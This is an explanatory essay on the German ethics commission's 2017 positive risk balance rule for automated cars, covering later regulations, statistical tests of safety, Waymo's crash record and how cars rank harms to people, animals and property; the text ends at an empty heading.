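# The positive risk balance rule of Germany's ethics commission on automated driving

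## What did the German commission require of automated cars?

Under the positive risk balance rule, automated cars should be allowed on public roads only if they are expected to cause less harm than human drivers. It is the second of 20 ethical rules that Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) drew up for the transport minister. The rules concern automated driving systems, meaning hardware and software that perform the whole driving task, at least on certain roads and in certain conditions. The rules are advisory, but lawmakers in Germany and elsewhere have since adopted similar safety thresholds.

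The minister, Alexander Dobrindt, appointed the commission in July 2016, according to *The German Ethics Code for Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) by Christoph Luetge, a business ethicist who served on it. The commission first met on 30 September 2016 and presented its report in Berlin on 20 June 2017. Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired it. The other 13 members included lawyers, a philosopher, a Catholic auxiliary bishop, engineers, a Daimler board member, Volkswagen's head of research and development, the president of the motoring club ADAC and the head of the federation of consumer organisations. No member came from an association of pedestrians or cyclists.

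The commission concentrated on Levels 4 and 5 of the motor industry's automation scale. At Level 4, a driver can hand over all of the driving for defined types of road, speeds and surroundings. At Level 5, the car can drive itself everywhere. Neither kind was ready for the market in 2017, and the commission admitted that it was reasoning from assumptions about future technology. This explains much of its wording, since it had to decide when a state may license a machine that nobody had yet seen in ordinary traffic.

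### The wording of rule 2

The first of Rule 2's three sentences puts people's safety ahead of convenience and saved time. The official English translation obscures this by saying that the protection of individuals "takes precedence over all other utilitarian considerations". Readers may think the commission was rejecting utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one with the best total outcome, and refusing to add up harms and benefits. The German original, which Germany's federal government sent to parliament in August 2017 (Bundesregierung, 2017), has *Nützlichkeitserwägungen*, which means considerations of usefulness. Elsewhere in the report, the commission listed convenience, less stress, time gained and mobility for people who cannot drive as benefits of automated cars apart from safety. It used a different word, *utilitaristisch*, for the philosophical theory, but the translators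 rendered both as "utilitarian". The sentence leaves open whether one may sum harms across people, which the comparison at the end of the rule requires.

The commission also set the aim of reducing harm until none is left. It returned to this aim in rule 5, which names a significant improvement in road safety as the goal of development and regulation. A car only slightly safer than human drivers would therefore qualify for a licence but fall well short of what the commission wanted engineers to achieve.

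According to the last sentence, licensing is justifiable only if it "promises to produce at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". The commission called this test a positive balance of risks.

The word "promises" (*verspricht*) makes the test a forecast. An authority must decide on a licence before the cars are in general use, when nobody can have counted the injuries they cause or prevent. A licence can therefore be justifiable when issued and later turn out to have been a mistake. The commission partly covered this case by calling for official monitoring as well as licensing in rule 3, and by obliging manufacturers and operators in rule 11 to monitor the systems they have delivered and improve them where technically possible and reasonable. It wrote no rule on withdrawing a licence when the forecast fails. The positive risk balance rule also doesn't cover how to make such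 a forecast credible or how to check it against crash records.

"At least a diminution" sets a floor. Any reduction will do, however small.

"Harm" is a wider notion than accidents, since it takes in how badly people are hurt. Engineers usually define risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. The commission gave no formula, but one can put its test in those terms. If each kind of harm *i* has a probability *p* and a severity *s*, the risk of a way of driving is

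R = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + p₃s₃ + …

and the balance is positive when R for the automated system is lower than R for human drivers over the same travel. Automated cars may then cause some injuries that a human driver would have avoided, provided that they prevent more harm than they add.

The vaguest term in the rule is "human driving". The German, *menschliche Fahrleistungen*, means roughly "human driving performance", and it is unclear in both languages whose driving is meant. The baseline could be the average of everyone on the road, including drunk drivers, or it could be a sober and attentive driver. The same car could pass against the first baseline and fail against the second.

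### Permission, residual risk and duty

In rule 3 the commission made the state responsible for guaranteeing the safety of the systems it approves. It also addressed the objection that some automated cars will kill people whatever their makers do. It held that risks remaining after all reasonable technical precautions do not rule out introducing automated driving if the balance is "fundamentally positive". Lawyers commonly use the German adverb, *grundsätzlich*, to mean "as a rule", with exceptions allowed, so the English may sound firmer than the original. The commission offered the electronically controlled lift as a precedent. People feared it at first and it still breaks down now and then, but it is among the safest means of mass transport in the world.

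The allowance covers only risks that are technologically unavoidable. A manufacturer that ships a car with a defect it could have removed cannot use rule 3 to excuse the defect on the grounds that the fleet as a whole is safer than human drivers. This reading fits the commission's remarks on liability, which compare automated systems with airbags. In the commission's view, a death caused by an airbag that inflates wrongly is still a wrong, but the manufacturer is not liable if it did everything that could reasonably be expected to keep such risks low.

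A positive risk balance is necessary to justify licensing automated cars, but it is not sufficient, because the commission set further conditions. Under rule 14, for instance, automated driving is justifiable only to the extent that conceivable attacks on its computer systems do not cause harm that lastingly shatters public confidence in road transport. A fleet with an excellent safety record could still fail to meet this condition.

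The commission was much more guarded on the separate question of whether anyone has a duty to introduce automated cars. It wrote in the first sentence of rule 6 that introducing more highly automated systems "may be socially and ethically mandated" if this makes use of existing potential to limit damage. The German wording is equally tentative (*kann … geboten sein*). This possible duty concerns making the technology available, and the commission immediately went on to object to forcing people to use it. A wide range of systems meet the conditions for permission but fall outside the possible duty, so a state may license them but does nothing wrong if it declines.

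Much of this did not reach the public. iMOVE's *Germany releases report on the ethics of automated and connected driving*, a notice from an Australian transport research centre, reproduces the ministry's key findings. The first is that automated driving "is an ethical imperative if the systems cause fewer accidents than human drivers", where rule 6 has the more cautious "may be". In the summary, a positive balance is also enough to create a duty, whereas in rule 2 it is only a minimum requirement for a licence.

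The change from harm to accidents also matters. Suppose, with invented figures, that human drivers have 100 crashes over some distance, one of them fatal, and that automated cars have 60 crashes over the same distance, two of them fatal. The ministry's wording would create a duty to introduce the automated cars, because they have fewer accidents. Under the commission's wording, a regulator who gives deaths their proper weight could not even license them, because they have twice as many fatal crashes.

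Other bodies close to the commission paraphrased it differently again. *BMVI Ethics Commission publishes automated driving guidelines* (2017), a news item from acatech, the engineering academy whose president sat on the commission, describes the requirement as systems being "consistently safer than human drivers", which it explains as consistently reducing physical injuries. Rule 2 does not contain the word "consistently". The federal government's action plan of August 2017 was more faithful and kept the conditional form of rule 6 almost word for word. Anyone who cites the commission for the view that automated driving is a moral obligation is very probably citing the press summary.

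### How much safer is safe enough?

In its discussion of responsibility for software, the commission repeated that automated functions must be "statistically safer than human drivers" before anyone deploys them. It then asked how much safer they would have to be for society to accept them, and what methods would give reliable confidence in the answer. Neither the commission nor the government's action plan gave a number or named a method.

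Hermann Winner, then head of automotive engineering at the Technical University of Darmstadt, said in Science Media Center's *Ethik-Kommission zum automatisierten Fahren legt Richtlinien vor* (2017) that one could derive hardly any concrete programming guidelines from the commission's rules, as technical experts had expected. His example was rule 8, on dilemmas, but the remark also fits rule 2, because a developer needs both a margin and a human baseline to know when the work is done.

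The choice of baseline can matter more than the margin. In another invented example, careful drivers do 90% of all driving and cause 1 serious injury per unit of distance, while drunk, exhausted or reckless drivers do the other 10% and cause 11. The average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 11 = 2. An automated system with 1.5 serious injuries over the same distance would cause 25% fewer than the average driver but 50% more than a careful one.

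The comparison that serves the commission's purpose depends on whose driving the system replaces. If it took over all trips, injuries would fall by a quarter and the balance would be positive. If only careful drivers bought it, injuries on their trips would rise by half, and the balance would be negative even though the car is safer than the average driver. A regulator who uses the careful driver as the benchmark prevents that increase but keeps the system off the road, which also prevents the one-quarter reduction that would have followed if everyone had switched.

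The two standards also differ in kind. An average is a statistic that one can in principle calculate from crash and mileage records. The careful driver is partly a norm for how people ought to drive, and somebody has to define it before comparing anything with it.

### The threshold in later law

Lawmakers have since had to pick a baseline. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) compares the wording of German, British, EU and UN rules. The table draws on that review and on the official text of *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). For the new UN rules on automated driving systems, it also uses a legal explainer, Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

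| Text | Human baseline | Result required | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 2 of the commission, 2017 | human driving | less harm | Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving |
| German ordinance (AFGBV), section 9 | general risk typical of local traffic | no significant danger beyond it | Nolte and colleagues |
| German ordinance (AFGBV), Annex 1 | human-driven vehicles | greater safety | Nolte and colleagues |
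| EU Regulation 2022/1426, as published | manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations | no increase in overall risk | European Commission |
| UN Regulation No. 157, lane keeping | competently and carefully driven manual vehicle | no increase in overall risk | Nolte and colleagues |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | careful and competent human drivers | equal or greater safety | Nolte and colleagues |
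| UN rules on automated driving systems, 2026 | competent and careful human driver | equal or greater safety | Inside Global Tech |

The idea of a positive balance had official backing in Germany, but the country ended up with the most confused text, a 2022 ordinance on how authorities grant permits for Level 4 vehicles on German roads. To get an operating area approved, an applicant must show in effect that the vehicle is as good as local human drivers, while the test cases in the annex must prove that it is better. Nolte and colleagues call the two targets contradictory, though one could instead apply the first to the area and the second to the vehicle, in which case the stricter would govern in practice. Only the annex matches rule 2, since a vehicle that merely equals human drivers does not reduce harm.

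Other clauses in the ordinance are stricter. Operation must not endanger life and limb at all, and the authority has to revoke a permit if it emerges that such hazards "cannot be ruled out". No car on a public road could meet that standard if an authority took it literally, and it conflicts with rule 3, which allows for unavoidable residual risk. Nolte and colleagues warn that this creates legal uncertainty for developers. They urge the German government to clarify the text, which can be revised because the German acts are subject to repeated evaluation until 2030.

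The EU regulation, as published in August 2022, does not mention a "competently and carefully driven" vehicle in its definition of unreasonable risk, although the review attributes that phrase to both the EU regulation and the UN lane-keeping regulation. The EU definition compares the system with a manually driven vehicle in similar services and situations, within the operating conditions for which the maker designed the system. That standard is closer to an average than to an ideal, but a driverless shuttle would naturally be compared with shuttles that have drivers rather than with traffic in general. The definition may have changed since then. The European Commission amended the regulation in March 2026, and a recital on Europalov, a Norwegian site that tracks EU legislation, explains that alignment with the UN framework required changes to several definitions. The law now in force is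 set out in the consolidated version of 24 March 2026.

Britain explicitly chose the careful driver as its benchmark. Nolte and colleagues report that the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 obliges the Secretary of State to issue safety principles, which must ensure that automated vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is probably stricter than rule 2, even though it accepts equality, because careful and competent drivers should cause less harm than drivers as a whole, so a system that matches them over the same trips would beat the average. At the time of their review, the government had not yet issued the detailed regulations that the Act needs, so it was unclear what developers would have to do to meet the standard. Nolte and colleagues still rated the Act the most consistent of the texts they reviewed.

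The UN rules use nearly the same phrase. A UN forum on vehicle standards adopted them in June 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the European Union, China, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States supported the rules, and that they would enter into force in roughly a month. That timing was wrong for No. 185, the regulation that most concerns European states. In a notice of 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than one-fifth of them do. As of early December 2026, it is not yet in force. One of the officials responsible told AFP, in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, that they expected it to enter into force in January 2027.

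Even then the regulation will not set the number that the commission left out. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explained that the draft avoided a single performance metric and instead required a "safety case", a structured argument from evidence that the vehicle is safe enough for the market. Much then depends on how the competent and careful driver is defined, and two proposals would give manufacturers a large say in that. The United Kingdom's proposed guidance of 31 May 2026, which appears in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), says that manufacturers should explain how they determine and apply the concept, with allowance for national differences. A fuller proposal for the same paragraph, also on GlobalAutoRegs, does not presume that any one approach is better. A manufacturer could build its case on a reference driver, standards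 of behaviour, or a mixture, and should appropriately select and interpret any data it uses about a population of drivers.

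## How can one tell whether automated cars are safer, and is that enough?

A manufacturer can only forecast the risk balance before launch. After launch, anyone with the crash reports and mileage can check the forecast.

### Forecasting the balance

Engineers at BMW worked out a detailed method for the forecast. They measure safety performance as the average distance driven between crashes:

S = m / n

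Here *m* is the distance driven in a year and *n* is the number of crashes of a given severity in that year. The balance is positive if S is higher for the automated system than for human drivers. Since yearly figures fluctuate, the engineers average the human value over several years and add a margin of two standard deviations (σ):

S(automated) ≥ average S(human) + 2σ

The margin matters most for deaths. On German motorways, the average distance between fatal crashes involving a car ranged from 591 to 782 million kilometres, depending on the year. A company that used a bad year as its baseline would have a much easier target than a competitor that used a good one. The engineers recommend a further safety factor for uncertainty about data and development tools.

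Deciding which crashes to count takes some judgement. The engineers include crashes at 180 km/h in the total for human drivers, because a system that never exceeds 130 km/h prevents them by driving more slowly. They count crashes regardless of who was at fault. Their baseline is the average of all drivers, attentive or not, and they concede that it also reflects guardrails and the driver assistance already fitted to many cars.

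They tried the method on an invented motorway system that drives at up to 130 km/h, cannot change lanes, and sometimes asks a human to take over. In simulation, crash risk fell by 57.3% when another vehicle cut in and by 11.5% when the car passed a motorway entrance. When the car reached the end of a traffic jam or encountered a jaywalking pedestrian, the risk stayed the same or rose slightly, although the pedestrian crashes became less severe. Risk also rose in some cases where the driver failed to respond and the car braked to a halt in its lane. After weighting the scenarios by how often such conflicts occur in the national statistics, the engineers calculated 31.8% fewer crashes and presumed the balance would be positive.

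That total is a number of crashes, but rule 2 is about harm, so a regulator would also want to see the crashes broken down by severity, which the method allows. The result also depends on how closely the simulated human drivers resemble real ones, which the engineers say needs more work.

Confirming such a forecast with real crash data takes a long time. In another of the engineers' examples, a manufacturer sells 5,000 automated cars a year, and each drives 5,000 km a year on motorways in automated mode. After five years the fleet has driven about 310 million km, roughly half the average distance between two fatal crashes.

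### Why deaths take so long to count

Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, use a US average of one death per 74 million miles. Suppose that automated cars have the same death rate and that deaths occur independently of one another. The chance of driving *m* million miles without a death is then e^(−m/74). To be 95% confident that the true rate is lower, one needs a distance at which a clean record would be no more than 5% likely:

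e^(−m/74) ≤ 0.05, so m ≥ 74 × ln 20 ≈ 74 × 3.0 ≈ 222

The fleet therefore has to drive about 222 million miles without a death, or about 351 million miles if there is one death. In Britain, where Koopman and Widen put the average at one death per 192 million miles, the fleet would have to drive about 575 million miles without a death.

Even a car whose true death rate was half that of human drivers would probably fail this test, because it would have only a 22% chance of driving 222 million miles without a death.

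The national average is also a poor baseline for individual cities. Awan (2026), in *Waymo research*, reports that human drivers on surface streets in Memphis were involved in fatal crashes at 8.4 times the rate of drivers in Boston. The national rate is about three times Boston's and a third of Memphis's, so the distance needed would be roughly three times as long in Boston and a third as long in Memphis.

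Injury rates can be compared much sooner because injury crashes are far more common than fatal ones. The robotaxi company Waymo uses a human rate of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles for its operating areas. At that rate, 0.8 million miles without an injury crash would be enough for the same confidence. However, a lower injury rate doesn't guarantee a lower death rate, because a system could avoid thousands of minor collisions and still have a rare fault that kills. Koopman and Widen question how accurately anyone can use milder crashes to predict deaths.

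### Waymo's record

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, has by far the most useful record. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The table compares its crashes with the number expected of average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The counts in the first three rows are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes.

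| Type of crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | Waymo |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | Waymo |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | Waymo |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | Waymo |
| Injury crash with a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | Waymo |
| Injury crash with a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% | Waymo |
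| Injury crash, one vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% | Waymo |

Chance alone is very unlikely to explain why there were only three serious crashes. The 95% confidence interval extends up to about nine, which would still be 85% fewer than expected.

The human baseline comes from police reports and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same counties. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. Because drivers fail to report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police, Waymo scales up the human injury rate. Without this correction, the reduction would still be about 74%.

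These are a company's figures about its own product. The best independent check is *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers. It covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. After removing duplicates and incidents that a reasonable person would not have reported to the police, the researchers found that Waymo's cars were in 68% fewer police-reportable crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers.

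The two analyses agree on injuries, but their figures for San Francisco look very different. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there, the largest reduction for any city it lists, while IIHS found 35% fewer police-reportable crashes.

Part of the gap may arise because Waymo counts injuries rather than all reportable crashes and adjusts the human rate for the districts it serves. Streetsblog USA's *report waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests that inconsistent standards for which crashes count as police-reportable may also contribute. In Austin, IIHS found a rate 4% above the human rate, but the sample was small.

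Both analyses compare automated cars with the average driver, a benchmark that includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo explains that a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers is hard to calculate because nobody has good figures for the miles they drive. The record therefore supports a positive balance against average driving, but doesn't by itself show how the cars compare with a careful driver, the stricter British and UN benchmark. Some indirect evidence comes from a study of 127 million miles that Awan describes, in which Waymo avoided 359 injury crashes. Of these, 53% were between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m., when impaired driving is most common. About 170 were at other times, so drunk drivers at night cannot explain the whole advantage.

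Empty cars also complicate the comparison, because they have no one inside to be hurt. Jang (2026) found in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* that 52% of driverless crashes involved a car with no passenger. In one comparison, someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the crashes with human drivers, and empty cars accounted for about 42% of that gap. Waymo replies that its count includes people outside the car, and that airbag deployments, which do not depend on passengers, fell just as much.

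An empty car reduces harm because it has no occupants to injure in a crash, but it also adds miles without passengers. If half of Waymo's miles were empty, its rate of injury crashes per mile with a passenger would be twice its rate per mile driven, and the 82% reduction would shrink to 64%.

Waymo has passed 222 million miles but publishes no separate comparison of deaths, because it considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant result in the areas where it operates. The 222 million threshold assumes no deaths and uses the national death rate as the benchmark, so passing it does not by itself prove that the cars are safer.

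### Other operators and the freeway ban

One company's record cannot establish that automated cars in general are safer. According to IIHS, other US operators do not publish their driverless mileage, so their crash rates cannot be calculated. Californian regulatory data up to August 2023 did allow an early comparison. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, found that in San Francisco driverless Waymo cars crashed less often per mile than Uber drivers, while its competitor Cruise's cars crashed more often. They considered the samples too small for firm conclusions. Cruise suspended its operations after a crash in October 2023.

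Without mileage data, Jang compared the mix of crash types across all operators, which does not show how often the cars crash. Single-vehicle crashes made up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones, and in rear-end collisions the driverless car rarely ran into the other vehicle.

A good record on city streets does not carry over to other roads either. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, 2026). The department called Waymo's driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" after cars repeatedly entered construction zones. One car had also tried to pass a police traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back traffic. Waymo then stopped freeway driving in all five areas where it had offered it (Aguilar Prieto,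 *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). The California restriction stays in place until the company corrects the problems (KQED, *'Hazard to Public Safety'*, 2026).

Safety problems led Waymo to halt freeway rides in California for the second time in 2026, according to Potter. The company's published comparison could not have revealed the hazard, because it covers only surface streets.

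### Is a positive balance enough?

Koopman and Widen, an engineer and a law professor, call a positive risk balance necessary but insufficient. Their main worry is risk transfer, in which a change lowers total harm but raises the risk to some group. In their example, automated cars kill 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. The public may reject such cars even though they save 900 lives overall.

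Waymo's figures show no such transfer to pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, whose injury crashes fell by at least as much as the total. But Koopman and Widen also list children, people with disabilities and road workers, and Waymo publishes no separate results for them. Road workers are the most exposed when a car drives into a construction zone, so the freeway incidents are a better reason for concern than anything in the table.

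*Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, a 2020 report by an expert group of the European Commission, recommends that no category of road user should face a greater risk of harm, even if total harm falls. It also suggests that automated cars adapt their behaviour to reduce existing inequalities in risk. The first recommendation is attractive, but it becomes harder to test as the categories get narrower. Waymo's record includes only seven injury crashes involving pedestrians, too few to show whether children or wheelchair users are safer.

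A separate objection concerns negligence. A driver who runs a red light and kills someone cannot use decades of careful driving as a defence, and Koopman and Widen want the same standard for computers. On this point they are closer to the commission than their criticism of net risk suggests, since the commission did not accept a good overall record as an excuse for avoidable defects either.

Their third concern is what they call a risk subsidy. Suppose a car has automatic emergency braking, which makes it much safer than older cars, and a self-driving function that makes it somewhat more dangerous. The car may still be safer than average even though the automation itself does harm. The evidence suggests that this is not the case for Waymo. According to Waymo's summary of a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, its cars had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims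 than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. The reductions relative to all human-driven cars were only slightly larger, at 88% and 92%.

The hardest objection to test is that one software fault could affect a whole fleet at once. Human drivers make their mistakes separately, and the calculation on deaths assumes that automated cars do too. A faulty update could make that assumption false overnight. Based on Waymo's record, a single fault would have to cause about 55 serious crashes to cancel out those the fleet has avoided so far. That is a lot of crashes, but past mileage cannot rule out such a fault.

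### The cost of waiting

Demanding more than a positive balance delays the release of cars that are already safer than human drivers. Kalra and Groves (2017), of the RAND Corporation, compared releasing cars that are only slightly safer than human drivers with waiting years for much better ones, and found that early release would prevent more harm. To use invented figures, if human drivers kill 1,000 people a year and automated cars would kill 900, a ten-year wait would lead to 1,000 more deaths. Waiting is worthwhile only if it makes the later cars better than they would otherwise have been, or if early crashes would turn the public against the technology.

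A 10% improvement is very hard to verify, however. Over a distance in which human drivers would cause N deaths, chance variation is about √N, so a 10% drop can be distinguished from chance with 95% confidence only when 0.1N exceeds 1.645√N. That requires a distance in which human drivers would cause about 271 deaths, which is 20 billion miles at the US death rate and more than 70 times what Waymo has driven. A regulator who accepted such a small margin would be relying almost entirely on forecasts.

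The public may want a safety improvement far greater than 10%. Koopman and Widen cite a survey by Liu and colleagues (2018), who found that people might tolerate cars four to five times as safe as human drivers, but would broadly accept them only if they were a hundred times as safe. Waymo's injury crash rate is five to six times lower than human drivers', and its serious crash rate is about 19 times lower.

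The commission asked for more than a favourable overall balance of risk. Under rule 5, developers must design cars to drive defensively and with foresight, and to pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users. This requirement is weaker than the EU group's because it allows some increases in a group's risk, but it applies however good the overall balance is. The rule also mentions confining automated cars to traffic environments they can control. California in effect did this when it kept Waymo on city streets.

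## What must a car protect first when harm cannot be avoided?

Even a fleet much safer than human drivers will have some crashes, so engineers must decide in advance what the car should protect first. Rule 7 of the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving gives priority to people. When a hazard is unavoidable despite all technical precautions, the system must accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to people.

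The rule applies only after precautions have failed, because rule 5 already requires engineers to prevent situations in which harm is unavoidable. It also requires only what is technically feasible, so a car need not put a child first if it cannot distinguish the child from a cardboard box.

### People, animals and property

Rule 7 treats animals and property alike. In the discussion that follows the rules, however, the commission said that protecting "highly developed" animals should always take priority over avoiding simple, calculable damage to property, provided that nobody gets hurt. The full ranking is therefore people, then highly developed animals, then property. For example, a car should hit a fence to avoid a horse, but it should hit the horse if that is the only way to avoid a cyclist.

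The commission reasoned that humans have a duty to protect animals from harm because animals can feel, even though they do not have human status. It cited Article 20a of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, which obliges the state to protect animals, and section 90a of the Civil Code, under which animals are not things, although the rules on things still apply to them with adjustments. It also cited section 1 of the Animal Welfare Act, on sparing animals pain and suffering. The commission did not explain which animals are highly developed. Dogs surely are, but engineers would also need to know whether pigeons and hedgehogs are.

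The English report overstates the ranking by describing "preference always being given" to property damage over injury. The German text that the federal government sent to parliament has *grundsätzliche Bevorzugung*, a preference as a rule. Only human life has unconditional priority in both versions. The German wording leaves room for rare cases in which a minor injury is the lesser evil. The government ruled out such exceptions in its action plan of August 2017, which promised binding rules under which avoiding injury always comes before avoiding property damage.

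### The tanker and the power grid

The commission itself raised the best objection to rule 7, which is that damage to property can go on to hurt people. Its examples were an oil spill from a road tanker and the collapse of a big city's power grid.

Suppose a car can no longer stop in time. It can clip a cyclist, with a 30% chance of injuring them, or run into a tanker, with a 5% chance of causing a fire that injures 20 people (these figures are invented). Hitting the tanker would cause an average of 0.05 × 20 = 1 injury, while hitting the cyclist would cause 0.3. A car programmed simply to hit objects rather than people would hit the tanker.

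These cases show that what a car hits does not reliably predict who will suffer, not that property sometimes matters more than people. The commission accepted this and wrote that consistently minimising injuries also requires estimating the later effects of property damage.

The commission kept the rule because cars could not make such estimates. It preferred a simple rule that engineers could implement, and that offered the greatest reduction in accidents in most cases, to a more accurate one that was beyond the available technology. That is sensible, since cars meet far more parked vehicles and garden walls than electricity substations. But the argument depends on the technology of 2017. If a car can recognise a tanker and estimate the danger of hitting it, the commission's own reasoning supports using that information.

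### A dog on the road

Rule 7 is also written as if the car knew what would happen. In practice it has only probabilities.

In another invented case, a dog runs into the road too close for the car to stop. If the car brakes in its lane, it will kill the dog but injure no people. If it swerves, it will miss the dog but have a 1 in 1,000 chance of injuring an oncoming cyclist. Under rule 7 the car should stay in its lane, and most people would probably agree. Cars that always swerved would injure about one cyclist for every 1,000 dogs they saved.

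The answer is less obvious if the chance of injury is 1 in 10 million. Let *D* stand for how bad the dog's death is, *H* for how bad the injury is, and *p* for the chance of injury. Swerving then does less expected harm when

p × H < D, so p < D / H

If injuring the cyclist is 10,000 times as bad as killing the dog, the car should stay in its lane when swerving has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing that injury, and swerve when the chance is 1 in 10 million. If people have absolute priority, no number of dogs' deaths can outweigh one injury, so the car must kill the dog however small the risk to the cyclist.

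If people had absolute priority over animals, a car might not be allowed to brake for a small dog, because hard braking slightly raises the chance that the vehicle behind will hit the car. It would have to drive over the dog even if that reduced the risk to people by only one in a billion. The dog would count only when two manoeuvres carried exactly the same risk to people, which almost never happens. The commission's condition for protecting animals, that nobody gets hurt, has the same problem if read strictly, because no manoeuvre at speed rules out injury completely. Engineers need a level below which a risk to people is negligible, and the commission did not set one.

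### Ordinary driving

The same logic would make normal traffic impossible. A car that passes a row of parked vehicles at 50 km/h rather than 30 saves its passengers a few seconds but slightly raises the danger to a child who might step out. If protecting people had absolute priority over saving time, the car would have to keep slowing until it stopped. The commission clearly did not want this, since it accepted residual risk in rule 3 and limited rule 7 to unavoidable hazards.

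As Nolte and colleagues point out, very cautious driving sacrifices mobility, so developers have to find a balance between the two.

However, it is hard to tell when rule 7 starts to apply. A car plans its path continuously, and a dog 100 metres away becomes an unavoidable hazard only gradually. If the priority of people took effect all at once, the car's behaviour would change abruptly at an arbitrary point.

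Some researchers therefore treat all driving as a matter of distributing risk. Kriebitz, Max and Lütge (2022), in *The German Act on Autonomous Driving*, cite work by Maximilian Geisslinger and colleagues on trajectory planning, which means choosing the path a car will follow. The distance a car keeps from a cyclist or a lorry affects how much danger each person is in, even when no crash is imminent.

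For example, a car might be overtaking a cyclist while a lorry is in the next lane. If the car stays in the middle of its lane, the cyclist has a 4 in a million chance of serious injury and the car's passenger has a 1 in a million chance. If it moves 30 centimetres towards the lorry, each has a 2 in a million chance. Total risk falls from 5 to 4 in a million, but the passenger's risk doubles. Rule 7 does not help here, because both options put people at risk.

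In *Integrating ethical principles into AI systems*, a doctoral dissertation from a joint project with Geisslinger, Poszler (2024) asks what a fair distribution of such risks would be. The dissertation develops a decision model for hazardous situations, with theoretical groundwork on responsibility, the protection of vulnerable road users, and adjusting the calculation to how critical the situation is. A gradual adjustment would avoid the abrupt boundary in rule 7, but somebody would have to choose the weights, and the commission was reluctant to let engineers do so where lives are at stake.

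### When every option hurts someone

The ranking does not cover cases where the car must choose between people. In rule 8, the commission held that nobody can standardise genuine decisions between one human life and another, or program them in a way that is beyond ethical doubt. Its argument relied on a distinction in German criminal law between a wrongful act and a blameworthy person. A driver who kills one person in an emergency to save several others acts unlawfully, but a court may find that the driver was not to blame. The court can consider the particular circumstances afterwards, while a programmer has to write a general instruction beforehand.

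The commission gave the example of a driver on a hillside road who sees children playing ahead and can drive either over the edge or towards them. A human driver can choose to accept death. If software makes the choice, someone else has decided whether the person in the car lives, even if most people would call the decision correct. The commission worried that the state might end up prescribing such decisions.

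Rule 9 forbids cars from distinguishing between people by age, sex, or physical or mental constitution. It also forbids offsetting victims, which means sacrificing one person to save others. People involved in creating traffic risks may not sacrifice those who are not involved. But the commission wrote that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable".

The commission argued that a car can be programmed to reduce the number of victims without offsetting them against one another, because nobody knows when the program is written who will be in a future crash. If the program lowers the risk of every road user equally, it is in everyone's interest, including that of the people it will later harm. The commission compared this with compulsory vaccination, which protects the population although a few people, whom nobody can identify beforehand, will suffer serious side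 effects.

Suppose everyone's yearly risk of injury is 10 in a million. A program that cuts this to 8 for everyone meets the condition. A program that cuts it to 5 for car passengers but raises it to 11 for an equal number of pedestrians reduces total harm, but fails because it transfers risk to the pedestrians. A program that lowers the risk to 5 for one group and 9 for the other would strictly fail too, because the reductions are unequal. That seems too severe, since the commission's reasoning requires only that each person is better off.

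The vaccination analogy also has a weak point. A vaccine harms some people by chance, but a car that swerves towards one pedestrian to miss three has already detected that pedestrian with its sensors. This is true even though the engineers did not know who the victim would be when they wrote the program.

The commission seems to have recognized the strength of this argument. It refused to conclude from the analogy that a car may sacrifice one person to save several, and it classed every killing or serious injury by an automated vehicle as a wrong. It drew on the Federal Constitutional Court's judgment of 15 February 2006, which struck down a provision of the Aviation Security Act allowing the armed forces to shoot down a hijacked passenger plane that terrorists meant to use as a weapon. In the commission's summary, sacrificing innocent people to save other potential victims treats those sacrificed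 as mere instruments. The commission acknowledged that constitutional lawyers and ethicists dispute this position, but thought that lawmakers should follow it.

The commission reached neither full consensus nor a satisfactory conclusion on what a car should do when several people are already in immediate danger. Suppose a car with failed brakes is sliding towards four people on a crossing, and can avoid three of them only by hitting the fourth. All four are already in danger, so steering would not endanger anyone who was safe. The commission found it reasonable to demand the option that kills the fewest people, but called for further study. The federal government promised in its action plan to continue that work.

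The commission was also unclear about people inside the car. It did not require them to give up their lives for others, but it forbade them to sacrifice people who are uninvolved. It did not say whether children playing on a road count as uninvolved, and the outcome in the hillside case seems to depend on that.

### What the law took over

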